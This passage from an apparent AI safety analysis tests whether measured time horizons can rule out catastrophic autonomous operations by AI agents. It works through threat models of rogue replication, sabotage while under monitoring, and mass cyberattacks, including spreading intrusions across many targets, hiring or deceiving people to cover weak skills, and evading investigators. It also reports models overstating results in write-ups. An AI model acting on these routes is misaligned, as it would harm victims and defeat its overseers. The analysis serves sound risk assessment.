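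A more basic difficulty for the inability argument is that the causes of the gap don't seem to apply to every harmful operation. Work inside a company goes wrong when the request is vague, the agent doesn't know how things are usually done there, or a colleague finds the result not good enough. Some harmful operations would have the same problems, and rogue replication, which involves landlords, payments and investigators, looks like one of them. Others look much more like METR's tests. Whether a piece of malicious code runs is as clear-cut as whether a unit test passes, and nobody has to approve the code. In the 2026 intrusions, the models carried the habits of their hacking exercises into real companies' systems, and the change from exercise to reality did not stop them.

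The argument that a system is unable to carry out an operation has to hold for every route, so its defender may reduce the measured horizon only by the amount that is right for the route most like a benchmark. For a break-in, that reduction could be close to zero. An average over office tasks is weak evidence of its size, and nobody has published a measurement of the gap between benchmark and real-world performance for any of the operations at issue.

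Employees also don't try to get the best performance out of a model. They type a short request and move on if the answer is poor, whereas a system pursuing its own aim could retry for days and improve its tools as it worked. Part of the gap that Naam measured may therefore come from how people use the models.

For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the measured horizon was a fair upper estimate. The suite still contained tasks the model failed, and the disputed runs were few enough to read one by one. The corrections METR could make came to a factor of about 2, and the gap between measured and practical ability probably worked in the opposite direction. The threat that most worried METR, a hidden agent surviving among hostile people, also involved the kind of messy work where agents do worse than expected. The same reasoning doesn't work for GPT-5.6 Sol or Mythos 5 because their horizons are unknown, so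 there is no figure to divide by 33.

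## What a 50 per cent horizon says about much longer tasks

Even a perfectly measured horizon gives only one point on the curve of success rate against task length. The argument's fourth premise is that a system whose horizon is far below the required length R has a negligible chance of completing a task of length R. How far below R the horizon must be depends on how fast the success rate falls for tasks longer than the horizon.

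Which horizon matters depends on what it is used for. A company deciding whether to let an agent pay its invoices unchecked needs the 99 per cent horizon, since one wrong payment in a hundred may be too many. Someone trying to rule out a catastrophe needs the 1 per cent horizon, or one at a much lower success rate, because a single success could be enough to cause one. METR publishes the 50 and 80 per cent horizons, and nobody measures the 1 per cent horizon.

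### Why nobody can read off either end

METR estimates that measuring a 99 per cent horizon needs about 300 varied tasks at each length, which agrees with simple statistics. An agent that fails 1 per cent of the time has about a 5 per cent chance (0.99^300) of completing 300 independent tasks without a failure, so testers need roughly that many successes in a row to be confident that the failure rate is below 1 per cent. Showing that a success rate is below 1 per cent would likewise take about 300 failures in a row, on much longer tasks. If the 1 per cent horizon were 720 hours, timing one person once on each of 300 tasks of that length would take 216,000 hours, or more than a hundred working years.

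Scoring errors also distort estimates at low success rates. If 2 per cent of the long tasks had a flaw that let a wrong answer pass, an agent that exploited those flaws would never drop below a 2 per cent success rate, and its measured 1 per cent horizon would be infinite. This is a realistic worry after GPT-5.6 Sol.

The existing tests stop well short of such lengths. METR wrote in a March 2026 note on modelling choices that its suite has no tasks over 30 hours and that its data barely constrain the long end of the curve. Any figure for the 1 per cent horizon therefore comes from extending a formula with two adjustable numbers, h and b. The 50 and 80 per cent horizons determine both numbers, and therefore every other horizon. METR warned in January that, as a result, an agent that improves at tasks it usually fails may end up with a lower 80 per cent horizon, because changing one end of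 the curve also changes the other.

The March note gives an example of the reverse. METR took Claude Opus 4.6's results and changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success. The altered results were strictly better, but the curve fitted to them was steeper, so the 50 per cent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80 per cent horizon nearly doubled, to just over two hours. By the formula, the predicted success rate on a 100-hour task would fall from about 22 per cent to about 10, so a few failures on very short tasks had roughly doubled that estimate.

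### Two curves through the same horizon

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50 per cent horizon of 162 minutes and an 80 per cent horizon of about 30 minutes, which makes b in METR's curve about 0.82. Extending the curve gives a success rate of about 16 per cent on a 20-hour task and a 1 per cent horizon near 720 hours, or more than four months of full-time work.

These figures are extrapolations, since nobody gave the model a 720-hour task. They also use inputs from November 2025, before METR corrected a regularisation error that made the fitted curves slightly too shallow and so overstated the chance of success on long tasks.

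The slope is also uncertain. METR's 95 per cent interval for the 80 per cent horizon ran from 9 to 80 minutes. With the 50 per cent horizon held at 162 minutes, the bottom of that interval implies 28 per cent success on a 20-hour task, and the top implies 2 per cent. This range is somewhat too wide, because METR estimates both horizons from the same runs and they tend to move together. METR also found in its March note that one slope shared by all models predicted unseen results better than a separate slope for each, so some of the apparent difference between models' slopes is probably noise.

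A simpler curve gives much lower success rates on long tasks. Ord proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of human work that a task contains. Its success rate then decays as a radioactive substance does, with the 50 per cent horizon as the half-life:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Ord found that a curve in which doubling the length of a task squares the success rate fitted Kwa and colleagues' data about as well as METR's curve did, with one adjustable number instead of two. It predicts that the 80 per cent horizon is about a third of the 50 per cent horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model Kwa and colleagues tested, the measured ratio was a quarter (15 minutes against 59), a difference Ord judged to be within the margin of error.

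For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a half-life of 162 minutes gives a success rate of about 0.6 per cent on a 20-hour task and a 1 per cent horizon of about 18 hours. The two curves cross at 162 minutes. At 20 hours their success rates differ by a factor of 27, and their 1 per cent horizons differ by a factor of 40.

Ord also gave a reason to expect a constant failure rate. If a long task is a chain of steps, and failing any step ruins the whole task, the chance of success shrinks by the same proportion with each added step. That would also mean that agents rarely recover from their mistakes. People seemed to do better. About half of the human attempts in METR's data succeeded at an hour and a half, and more than 20 per cent succeeded at 12 hours, compared with the roughly 6 per cent that a constant failure rate would have produced.

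### Ord's reversal

In January 2026, Hamilton (2026) fitted a slightly more general curve from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. The Weibull curve adds a second number, w, for how the failure rate changes as time passes:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^w)

When w is 1, this is Ord's half-life. The failure rate falls as the task goes on if w is below 1 and rises if w is above 1. Hamilton found values below 1 for every AI model.

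This finding led Ord to withdraw the half-life hypothesis in February, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A curve with an extra adjustable number always fits at least as well, so a better fit alone proves little, but every model's w was below 1 by a statistically significant amount. Ord put w at around 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people, so a person would succeed more often than an agent with the same 50 per cent horizon on tasks longer than that horizon.

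For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, the new curve falls between the other two on tasks longer than the 162-minute horizon:

| Human time for the task | METR's curve (b = 0.82) | Weibull curve (w = 0.6) | Half-life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 80% | 78% | 88% |
| 8 hours | 29% | 26% | 13% |
| 20 hours | 16% | 10% | 0.6% |
| 40 hours | 10% | 3% | 0.003% |
| *1% horizon* | *720 hours* | *63 hours* | *18 hours* |

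METR's curve and the Weibull curve are hard to tell apart up to 8 hours, where most of the data are, yet their 1 per cent horizons differ more than tenfold. Ord reports that METR's curve fits slightly better overall but finds the Weibull curve more plausible in principle. The curves also differ at high success rates, where Hamilton's 99 per cent horizons are about a twentieth as long as METR's curve implies. Ord mainly concludes that nobody knows the horizons at such success rates.

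### How wide the margin has to be

The fourth premise depends heavily on which curve is right. Suppose a developer wants the chance of an agent completing the required task to be at most one in a million. If agents have a half-life, the task has to be about 20 times as long as the measured horizon. The multiple is about 150 on the Weibull curve and about 20 million on METR's curve.

The forecaster's 2025 margin of 1,000 is ample on the half-life and Weibull curves. On METR's curve, a single attempt has about a 0.3 per cent chance of success, which is above the 0.1 per cent that Clymer and colleagues use to illustrate an acceptable risk for a whole deployment. By November 2026 the margin had fallen to about 50. With the same slopes, the chance of success is then about one in a quadrillion on the half-life curve, one in 1,400 on the Weibull curve and 4 per cent on METR's.

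METR's curve implies that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which fails half its three-hour tasks, would complete one in every 230 year-long projects. That is hard to believe, and METR, which chose the curve to find the point where success crosses 50 per cent, has never offered it as a guide to year-long work. But a safety case needs an upper limit on the chance of success, and the developer has no data to rule out the curve that gives the highest chance.

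The curves give closer estimates for tasks near the horizon, but those estimates are not reassuring. METR's 20-hour ceiling for OpenAI's models was half of Rein's 40-hour threshold. An agent with a 20-hour horizon would complete a 40-hour task between 25 and 36 per cent of the time, depending on the curve, so a horizon of half the threshold does not make success negligible.

### Do agents become steadier as they work?

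Ord and Hamilton read a w below 1 as a sign that an agent becomes less likely to fail as a task goes on. If that is right, an agent that has survived the first few hours of a harmful operation would have a good chance of finishing it. But the same curve can arise even if no individual agent becomes less likely to fail over time.

Suppose an agent has a half-life of 10 hours on half of all tasks and 1 hour on the other half, with a failure rate that never changes within a task. Its 50 per cent horizon is 2.6 hours, close to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's. It would succeed on 12.5 per cent of 20-hour tasks, whereas an agent with a single half-life of 2.6 hours would succeed on about 0.5 per cent. Nearly all of its successes at that length come from tasks with the 10-hour half-life, so its average failure rate appears to decline as tasks get longer. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to the 2025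 paper.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that any curve of METR's form with b at or below 1 could come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant failure rate. Zhao's model assumes that tasks differ in difficulty and that the mix of difficulties is the same at every length. Under these assumptions, the within-task w can be any number from b upwards. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's b of 0.82 is therefore compatible with a failure rate that falls slightly during a task, stays constant or rises steeply, and measuring the curve more accurately would not show which is true.

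Repeated runs of the same task can help show how the failure rate changes during a task. If the rate is constant, two runs of a one-hour task both succeed exactly as often as one run of a two-hour task. If the rate rises during a task, two runs both succeed more often than one run of a task twice as long, because failure is least likely in the early minutes. With a within-task w of 2, for example, two runs both succeed as often as one run of a task only 1.4 times as long. Zhao calculates w by comparing how often two runs both succeed with how often one run succeeds.

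Zhao applied the method to METR's public data and found no clear evidence, for any model, that the failure rate falls as a task goes on. For the five strongest models in METR's original suite, the rate appeared to rise, even when Zhao compared only runs from different batches to avoid errors that runs launched together might share. Results from the larger 2026 suite were less consistent. The rate appeared to rise for nine of the ten strongest models in the main analysis, but it did not clearly rise for any of them when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed people doing.

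These results depend on assumptions that nobody can check with METR's data, including that separate runs of a task are independent once its difficulty is fixed. Zhao's second explanation for a w above 1 is that the difficulty of tasks for agents may grow faster than the time people need for them, with no change in the agent as it works. Distinguishing the two explanations would require testing agents on the same task at several lengths.

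On Zhao's analysis, a 16 per cent success rate on 20-hour tasks probably means roughly that the agent is suited to one such task in six, rather than that it has a 16 per cent chance at any of them. The danger from a harmful operation of that length then depends on whether it is one of the tasks that suit the agent, which can't be determined from an average over software problems.

### When human time stops tracking difficulty

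All three curves also depend on difficulty continuing to rise with human time in the same way beyond 30 hours. That may not hold, since Nguyen and Fithian found a flat stretch between 2 and 30 minutes. They see no reason why newly built longer tasks should follow the roughly straight line of the existing ones, and they sketch a hypothetical curve that flattens and steepens again beyond a day.

The flat stretch that Nguyen and Fithian found covers a fifteenfold range of lengths. A similar stretch between one week and one year would seriously weaken the argument, because a margin of 50 would then be little better than a margin of 3. A steep stretch there would make the margin more significant than it seems. A fitted straight line would not show either, so they recommend publishing a plot of time against difficulty alongside the horizons.

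### Repeated attempts

An agent that fails a task can start again, and a harmful operation may need only one success. If ten attempts at a 20-hour task were independent and each had a 16 per cent chance of success, at least one would succeed about 83 per cent of the time. On that reasoning, paying for more runs could make an unreliable agent dangerous.

An AI system's repeated attempts at the same task are far from independent. Nguyen and Fithian looked at METR's sets of repeated runs, each by one system on one task. In 83 per cent of the sets, either every run succeeded or every run failed. They calculate that independent runs with METR's predicted success rates would have produced such uniform results in only about 60 per cent of sets. A system that has failed a task several times is therefore probably unable to do it.

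Alfredo Merlet Echavarría's reanalysis, which Zhao cites, shows the same pattern. The task length at which an agent has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding in all four runs was about 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50 per cent horizon. If the runs had been independent, it would have been more than seven times shorter, given GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's slope. This is good news for companies that want consistent results on tasks an agent has already shown it can do.

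Zhao's model gives a rough estimate of how much ten attempts would add for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The middle rows below combine that model with the slope of 0.82, so they are subject to the uncertainty in both.

| How attempts at the same task are related | Chance that at least one of ten succeeds at a 20-hour task |
|---|---|
| Independent, 16% each | 83% |
| Tasks differ, constant failure rate within each (w = 1) | 37% |
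| Tasks differ, rising failure rate within each (w = 2) | 26% |
| The agent always succeeds or always fails at a given task | 16% |

The strongest models in the larger suite typically have a within-task w of about 2, so ten attempts would raise the chance of success from 16 per cent to about a quarter. An evaluator who estimates the risk from a single attempt will miss this increase.

Correlation between attempts at the same task also makes failures less informative. When GPT-5.1-Codex-Max failed all five attempts at each of two projects longer than 20 hours, METR had ten failed runs but only two tasks. If the model either always succeeds or always fails at a given task, and can do one in six 20-hour tasks, it would have about a 70 per cent chance of failing both projects. The failures therefore cannot be used to distinguish METR's curve from a half-life.

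An operator can gain more by running different models than by running one model repeatedly. METR's composite agent, which took the best agent's result on each task, had a horizon of about 10 hours, nearly four times that of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. METR considers that level out of reach for anyone allowed one attempt per task, but someone who could run many different models and recognise which had succeeded might get closer to it.

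### When a harmful operation allows another attempt

A failed benchmark run costs only computing time, whereas a failed crime may bring in the police. Suppose each failed attempt has a chance e of ending the operation, through exposure or lost resources, and each attempt succeeds with chance p. If the attempts are independent, the agent eventually succeeds with probability

p / (p + (1 − p) × e)

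If each attempt has a 16 per cent chance of success (p) and each failure has a 10 per cent chance of ending the operation (e), an agent that keeps retrying would eventually succeed 66 per cent of the time. If half of all failures end the operation, that drops to 28 per cent. On the half-life curve, where p is 0.6 per cent, the agent would succeed only about 6 per cent of the time even if one failure in ten ended the operation. Retrying makes a large difference only when exposure is not much more likely than success. These figures are too high for an agent that keeps trying the same task, because its attempts are correlated.

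Rogue replication is the clearest case in which failed attempts have serious consequences. If METR is right that evading investigators takes much greater reliability, the relevant horizon for staying hidden is closer to the 99 per cent horizon than the 1 per cent one, because one slip can undo everything the agent has gained. Failure matters less when the agent is acquiring resources, because it can try another provider if it fails to open one account, and a refusal rarely brings an investigation.

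An AI agent that attempts sabotage inside an AI company also risks being caught when it fails, if anyone is monitoring its work. It often cannot tell whether an attempt worked, because a reviewer may have removed a hidden flaw without comment. If it tries again without knowing, it adds to the evidence against it.

An attacker can tell quickly and clearly whether a break-in has worked, and there are many possible targets. Repeating one task is pointless because the attempts tend to all succeed or all fail, but this is much less of an obstacle across different targets, since each is a different task. If an agent can carry out one in six 20-hour intrusions, attempts on ten unrelated targets would produce at least one success about 83 per cent of the time, the same as if each attempt had an independent one-in-six chance. Attempts on 600 such targets would succeed about 100 times. Shared software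 would make the results less even, because a method that works on one system would often work on others, and a repair to one could often be applied to the others.

A mass cyberattack could therefore succeed with an agent that fails most of its tasks, if the attack needs only some of its targets and the defenders do not react in time. When an operation depends on one particular system, such as a single company's servers, the agent cannot switch to another target. If it cannot do that task, running it a thousand times will not help much.

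## How horizons differ between software and other kinds of work

METR fits its curves almost entirely to software tasks. An autonomous catastrophe would probably also require other kinds of work, such as dealing with suppliers, using unfamiliar programs or doing research. The argument's fifth premise is that a system's horizon on all this work does not exceed its horizon on software. In the formula for the remaining margin, d is the horizon on this work divided by the horizon on software. The software horizon is a very cautious limit if d is a tenth, but if d is 10, a margin of 50 falls to 5.

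This gap between kinds of work is separate from the gap between tests and everyday use, which belongs under k. The factors of 33 and 41 that Naam calculated compare a benchmark with research work inside AI companies, so a developer who applied them under both k and d would count the same weakness twice.

### METR's comparison of nine benchmarks

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) was a first attempt to compare domains. It used public scores for many leading systems on nine existing benchmarks, all of which had some estimate of how long the questions take people.

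If a benchmark's scores were broken down by task or difficulty level, METR fitted its usual curve to them, with an allowance for lucky guesses on multiple-choice questions. If there was only an overall score, METR used the average slope from its software suite, about 0.87 in the formula for S(t), and found the horizon that would produce that score. On METR's own suite, this shortcut usually gave a result within 25 per cent of the full method's.

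| Kind of work (early 2025) | 50% horizon | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, programming contests, mathematics contests, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer through its screen or through web pages | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving (Tesla) | Measured by a different method | About 20 months |
| Answering questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | None |

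The computer-use gap was partly a matter of poor tools. The OSWorld paper traced 75 per cent of failures on its benchmark of simple desktop jobs to inaccurate mouse clicks. But agents were about as far behind people on WebArena, where they could read the structure of a web page as text. According to *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, the median OSWorld task took people about 112 seconds, and they succeeded about 73 per cent of the time, while the best systems of the day managed a little over 40 per cent.

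These results describe models from early 2025, so the ratios are not a reliable guide to current ones. METR put computer use about two years behind software and found it improving at a similar speed. A two-minute horizon that doubled every four months from March 2025 would have passed an hour by November 2026. Physical work was further behind. One of the main researchers on METR's original study wrote in January 2026 that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world was about two minutes. AI also struggled with paid office work at that stage. MIT FutureTech's *New MIT research overturns prior view* (April 2026) refers to findings that AI was failing at more than 95 per cent of remote freelance projects.

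In some domains, the time a task takes a human hardly predicts whether an AI system can do it. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs with real prices, the success rate of OpenAI's o1 had no significant correlation with a job's price, which should be a fair guide to the hours the job takes. METR found this surprising because the work resembles the tasks in its own suite, and six months later a METR researcher still had no explanation.

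The pattern was the same for questions about videos. Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly answered 81.7 per cent of questions about videos under two minutes long and 67.4 per cent about videos of 30 to 60 minutes. If that trend continued, its success rate would fall below half only for videos longer than 1,000 minutes. METR suspects that a longer video does not add steps to the work, since the question stays the same length.

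A safety case can't rely on task length in such a domain. METR left out benchmarks on which, for most models, doubling the time a human needs cut the odds of success by less than a factor of 1.28, which corresponds to a slope b of 0.36. At that slope, an agent would complete about 8 per cent of tasks a thousand times longer than its horizon, so its chance of success would not be negligible even with the forecaster's original margin.

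### Cyber operations

Planning might be the only long task in a widespread cyberattack, so it matters a great deal whether d is below 1 for hacking. METR's software suite includes some cybersecurity tasks, so the horizon for hacking is unlikely to differ much from the horizon for software.

An early measurement came from a public hacking contest. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (2025) reports that two AI teams entered four agents in Cyber Apocalypse, a capture-the-flag event in March 2025 with 8,129 registered human teams. The best agent finished in the top 10 per cent overall, and in the top 21 per cent of teams that solved at least one challenge. The organisers of the AI track then calculated a 50 per cent horizon from the times of the top 1 per cent of human teams. Because these teams work fast, their times give a lower horizon than those of METR's contractors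 would.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI systems, has tracked cyber horizons over a longer period. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* covers self-contained tasks in which a model must find and exploit a weakness in a practice system. Just over a third of the task lengths are based on how long experts took, and the rest are expert estimates. AISI reports 80 per cent horizons and limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models on equal terms.

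On that basis, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. GPT-5, a model of about the same age, had an 80 per cent horizon of 25 minutes on METR's software tasks. These figures suggest a d of about two-thirds, but AISI's token limit was less than a tenth of the largest METR has allowed, so the 16-minute cyber figure is probably too low.

The comparison looks different for stronger models. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt, even with the token limit. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed the limit. METR put the 50 per cent software horizon of an early Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. Because 80 per cent horizons are usually four to six times shorter, a 50 per cent horizon of 16 hours would imply an 80 per cent horizon of about three or four hours, well below the length of the cyber tasks that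 the model completed every time. There were only six tasks, only a few had human completion times, and METR's figure is a minimum, but d for this kind of hacking is probably not below 1 and may be above it.

Cyber horizons have also grown about as fast as software horizons. AISI estimated in November 2025 that cyber horizons were doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 it revised that to 4.7 months. It calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for software from METR's data. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were then well above AISI's cyber trend, and without a token limit they succeeded too often for AISI to calculate a horizon.

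AISI also tested the models on two cyber ranges, simulated company networks in which the attacker starts with a foothold and has to carry out a long attack. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack on one network in six of ten attempts, and the attack on the other in three of ten. Neither network had active defenders, so the results are good evidence that models can sustain a long technical attack but much weaker evidence that they could do so against someone trying to stop them. AISI is adding active defences to its tests.

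### Work that is hard to check

Agents do much worse on tasks where nobody can quickly tell whether they succeeded. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts, has driven much of the progress in programming and mathematics because a program can check the answers. The method is harder to apply when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new research direction, according to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review.

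METR added tasks of this kind in November 2026. In one, Kinniment and colleagues asked models to design AI evaluations for METR's own research, and METR's staff scored the designs. None was good enough to use, although Faisal reports that METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" for every model a year earlier. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR has only a few such tasks, so it is hard to tell how quickly models will improve at them.

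Two other studies of AI research support this. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents two unpublished research questions. The agents did all the engineering, but the researchers who had originally worked on the questions rejected both results. In October, Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026) tested whether models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models overstated their results in their write-ups. Two newer models, which already knew of the method, did better but did not fully solve the task.

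OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that the company's agents could carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue.

None of this gives a value for d, because METR's staff scored quality and Epoch measured a share of a gain, and neither is a length of human work. The findings are useful for METR's argument that AI will not soon speed up research tenfold, because that threat requires good research judgement. For the other threat models, the evidence is indirect. An agent hiding from investigators also has to make decisions with slow and unclear feedback, but recognising that a supplier has become suspicious may be a very different skill from designing an evaluation.

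Even within software, how easy a result is to check does not fully explain which tasks agents find hard. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon*, a LessWrong post, used GPT-5.4 to grade each of METR's tasks on a range of properties and find out which ones predict difficulty for AI. It concluded that simple, measurable properties do not describe the pattern well. A developer therefore has to measure d and can't work it out from a description of the work.

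*AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports OpenAI's figures for its own agents. They completed 79 per cent of checks on training runs and 46 per cent of research tasks that take two to four hours, but failed 75 per cent of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of a trained model. If the checks and the inference tasks were equally long, and success on both fell with task length at GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's slope of 0.82, the horizon for the checks would be about 19 times that for inference code.

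### Open problems in mathematics

In METR's 2025 comparison, mathematics and software had similar horizons, but the mathematics problems came from school contests. The clearest case of a software horizon understating what AI can do is research mathematics in 2026.

On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day over a sign error, as Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...*. The model had received about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *New Math from OpenAI*, so it solved or made progress on about 9 per cent. About 45 per cent of the papers came with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

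Unsolved problems have no measured human completion time, because nobody has solved them. If specialists have tried a problem and failed, it presumably needs months or years of work. As an illustration, if each problem would take a mathematician one working year and METR's curve applies with a slope of 0.82, a 9 per cent success rate implies a 50 per cent horizon of about 124 hours, or about three times the 40-hour software horizon of late 2026. If each problem would take ten years, the horizon is about 1,240 hours, or about 31 times the software horizon.

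These estimates are rough. Counting progress on a problem as a solution makes them too high, while using a single prompt, with very little effort to elicit the system's full ability, makes them too low. Mathematical problems also stay open because they are hard for people, and a system with different strengths will find some of them easy. Measuring difficulty by human time has this weakness in general, and it matters most for the longest tasks.

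For most of these results, people did not have to divide up the work beforehand, as they did for the large formal proofs. A model whose software horizon is about a week can apparently do some intellectual work that would take a person years. Few harmful operations consist of proving theorems, but designing faster algorithms is close to mathematics, and faster algorithms could speed up AI research or help an agent that is short of computing power.

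### An operation with parts in three domains

Suppose an agent must do three tasks to run independently of people, and it cannot split any of them. It must devise an algorithm that lets it run on cheaper computers, write the software that keeps its copies running, and negotiate with a company for computing power. Its software horizon is 40 hours. In the table, d is 30 for the algorithm, in line with the higher estimate for mathematics. Nobody has measured negotiation, so the table uses the one-fiftieth that METR found for computer use in 2025.

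| Part | Human time | d | Horizon for this work | Human time divided by horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 1,000 hours | 30 | 1,200 hours | 0.8 |
| Software | 200 hours | 1 | 40 hours | 5 |
| Negotiation | 30 hours | 1/50 | 0.8 hours | 37.5 |

Someone who knew only the software horizon would compare it with the longest part and find a margin of 25. But the agent would complete that part more often than not. The real obstacle is the negotiation, which is the shortest part for a person. The margin for an operation is

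margin = the largest value of L / (d × h), taken over all necessary parts

where L is the human time for a part, d is the ratio for that kind of work and h is the software horizon. A single part far beyond the agent's ability is enough to block the operation. The software horizon alone can show that a part is out of reach only if the part is software-like or harder for the model. An argument from the software horizon therefore has to assume that every necessary part is like this.

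The agent can also choose its route. Human planners would probably avoid the 1,000-hour algorithm and spend more time raising money for ordinary computers. An agent with these strengths would work on the algorithm instead, because a better one might halve the computing power it has to negotiate for. Even a careful estimate of the shortest route for human experts could therefore miss the easiest route for the AI.

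### Getting round the weakest part

An AI agent's weakness in one kind of work protects people only if the agent has to do that work itself. It could instead hire someone, trick someone into doing it, use a tool, or avoid the work, as Claude Mythos 5 did when it could not pay for a phone number.

Suppose the agent in the example hires a professional negotiator, and a person would need two hours to brief the negotiator and judge the outcome. With d still at one-fiftieth, the negotiation part falls from 37.5 to 2.5 times the agent's horizon. The margin for the whole operation falls to 5, which is the margin for the software part. If the parts succeed or fail independently, the chance of completing all three in one attempt rises from about 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 40 on the Weibull curve, and from about 1 in 180 to 1 in 28 on METR's.

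Hiring people has its own difficulties. The agent needs money, and if AI still fails at most freelance projects, the agent may struggle to earn any honestly. It also has to choose a competent person and judge the result in a domain where its own judgement is poor, so it could accept many bad results. People work at human speed, which gives defenders time, and anyone the agent has deceived may complain. But a hired person doesn't need to know what the work is for, and a catastrophe that people helped with unknowingly would still count as autonomous.

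Tools can remove other obstacles. An agent that clicks inaccurately doesn't need to click if a service accepts typed commands, and much of the computing industry already sells its services that way. A company can remove this kind of barrier by adding a feature for its customers' convenience, without any change in the model.

Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee was about two minutes. By that measure physical work looks like the strongest barrier, but it is also the work that people most readily do for strangers who pay them. A courier or a repair technician rarely asks why a customer wants a job done. The judgement that a hidden operation needs, such as whether investigators have noticed it and whether to stop, is much harder to buy because the adviser has to know about the operation. A developer looking for a part of an operation that an agent can't delegate would do better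 to test this judgement than to measure how long a physical task the agent can do.

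## How long a margin lasts as horizons grow

The argument's sixth premise is that the other five stay true for the whole period the argument covers. The length of a harmful operation may hardly change in that time, but horizons keep growing, so every margin shrinks. A developer who relies on a margin needs to know both how wide it is and how long it will last.

### How fast horizons have doubled

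METR re-estimated its horizons in January 2026 and found a doubling time of 196 days, which it describes as seven months, for models released between 2019 and 2025. For models released since 2023, the doubling time was 131 days, or a little over four months. In November, Kinniment and colleagues put the doubling time at 3.6 months.

The steady acceleration these figures suggest is uncertain because they cover different periods and different tasks. In January, METR had already found a doubling time of 89 days for models released since 2024, shorter than the November figure. Changing the tasks had also cut the estimate for models released since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Estimates for a single year vary even more because each depends on a handful of models. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, gave about 185 days for 2024 and 135 for the first part of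 2025.

METR's method doesn't force the growth to be exponential. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR doesn't use release dates to estimate the horizons, so the straight line on the logarithmic chart is an observation, which they don't dispute. In its original study, METR found that an exponential curve fitted much better than a linear one or a hyperbolic one, which speeds up without limit. METR has not fitted a curve that levels off, because it has seen no sign of slowing and the early part of such a curve looks just like an exponential. Its data therefore can't show when growth might slow.

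The recent pace may also be specific to software. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers. It warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

### From a margin to a date

A margin M takes log2(M) doublings to close, so with a doubling time D

time left = D × log2(M)

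| Margin | Doublings | At 196 days each | At 131 days each | At 3.6 months each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 5.3 years | 3.6 years | 3.0 years |
| 50 | 5.6 | 3.0 years | 24 months | 20 months |
| 10 | 3.3 | 21 months | 14 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 1.0 | 6 months | 4 months | 3.6 months |

The forecaster's 1,000-fold margin in 2025 would have lasted about five years, until 2030, with horizons doubling every six months. The 50-fold margin of November 2026 would last about 20 months at the November rate, until the middle of 2028. In little more than a year, the date when the margin would run out moved about two years earlier. The horizon grew twentyfold in that time, or 4.3 doublings, while the forecaster's rate would have produced two or three. Some of the difference may come from METR's change of tasks.

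Even these dates are too late for a safety case. They mark the point at which the horizon equals the required length, when the system would succeed half the time. A developer who needs the margin to stay above some minimum M0 has only

time left = D × log2(M / M0)

If M0 is 10, a margin of 50 lasts about eight months. If agents follow the Weibull curve and the developer wants an agent's chance of success to be below one in a million, M0 is about 150. The margin fell below that when the horizon passed 13 hours, probably in spring 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview.

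Margins can run out at different times for different kinds of work. The agent that had to write software and negotiate for computing power had margins of 5 and 37.5 respectively. If its software horizon doubles every 3.6 months and its negotiating horizon every seven, the software margin will run out in about eight months and the negotiating margin in about three years. A developer who applied the software rate to negotiation would expect the negotiating margin to run out in 19 months, which errs on the side of caution. If negotiation improved faster than software, the same mistake would lead the developer to overestimate how long the margin would last.

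### METR's six-month projection

METR set its 20-hour limit on OpenAI's models by repeatedly resampling its past data at random. Each resample gave a slightly different growth rate and a slightly different starting horizon for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR dated 60 days early to allow for unreleased models. For each future date, METR took the 97.5th percentile of the projected horizons, which only one resample in 40 exceeded. This gave 13 hours 25 minutes for April 2026, which METR rounded up to 20 hours.

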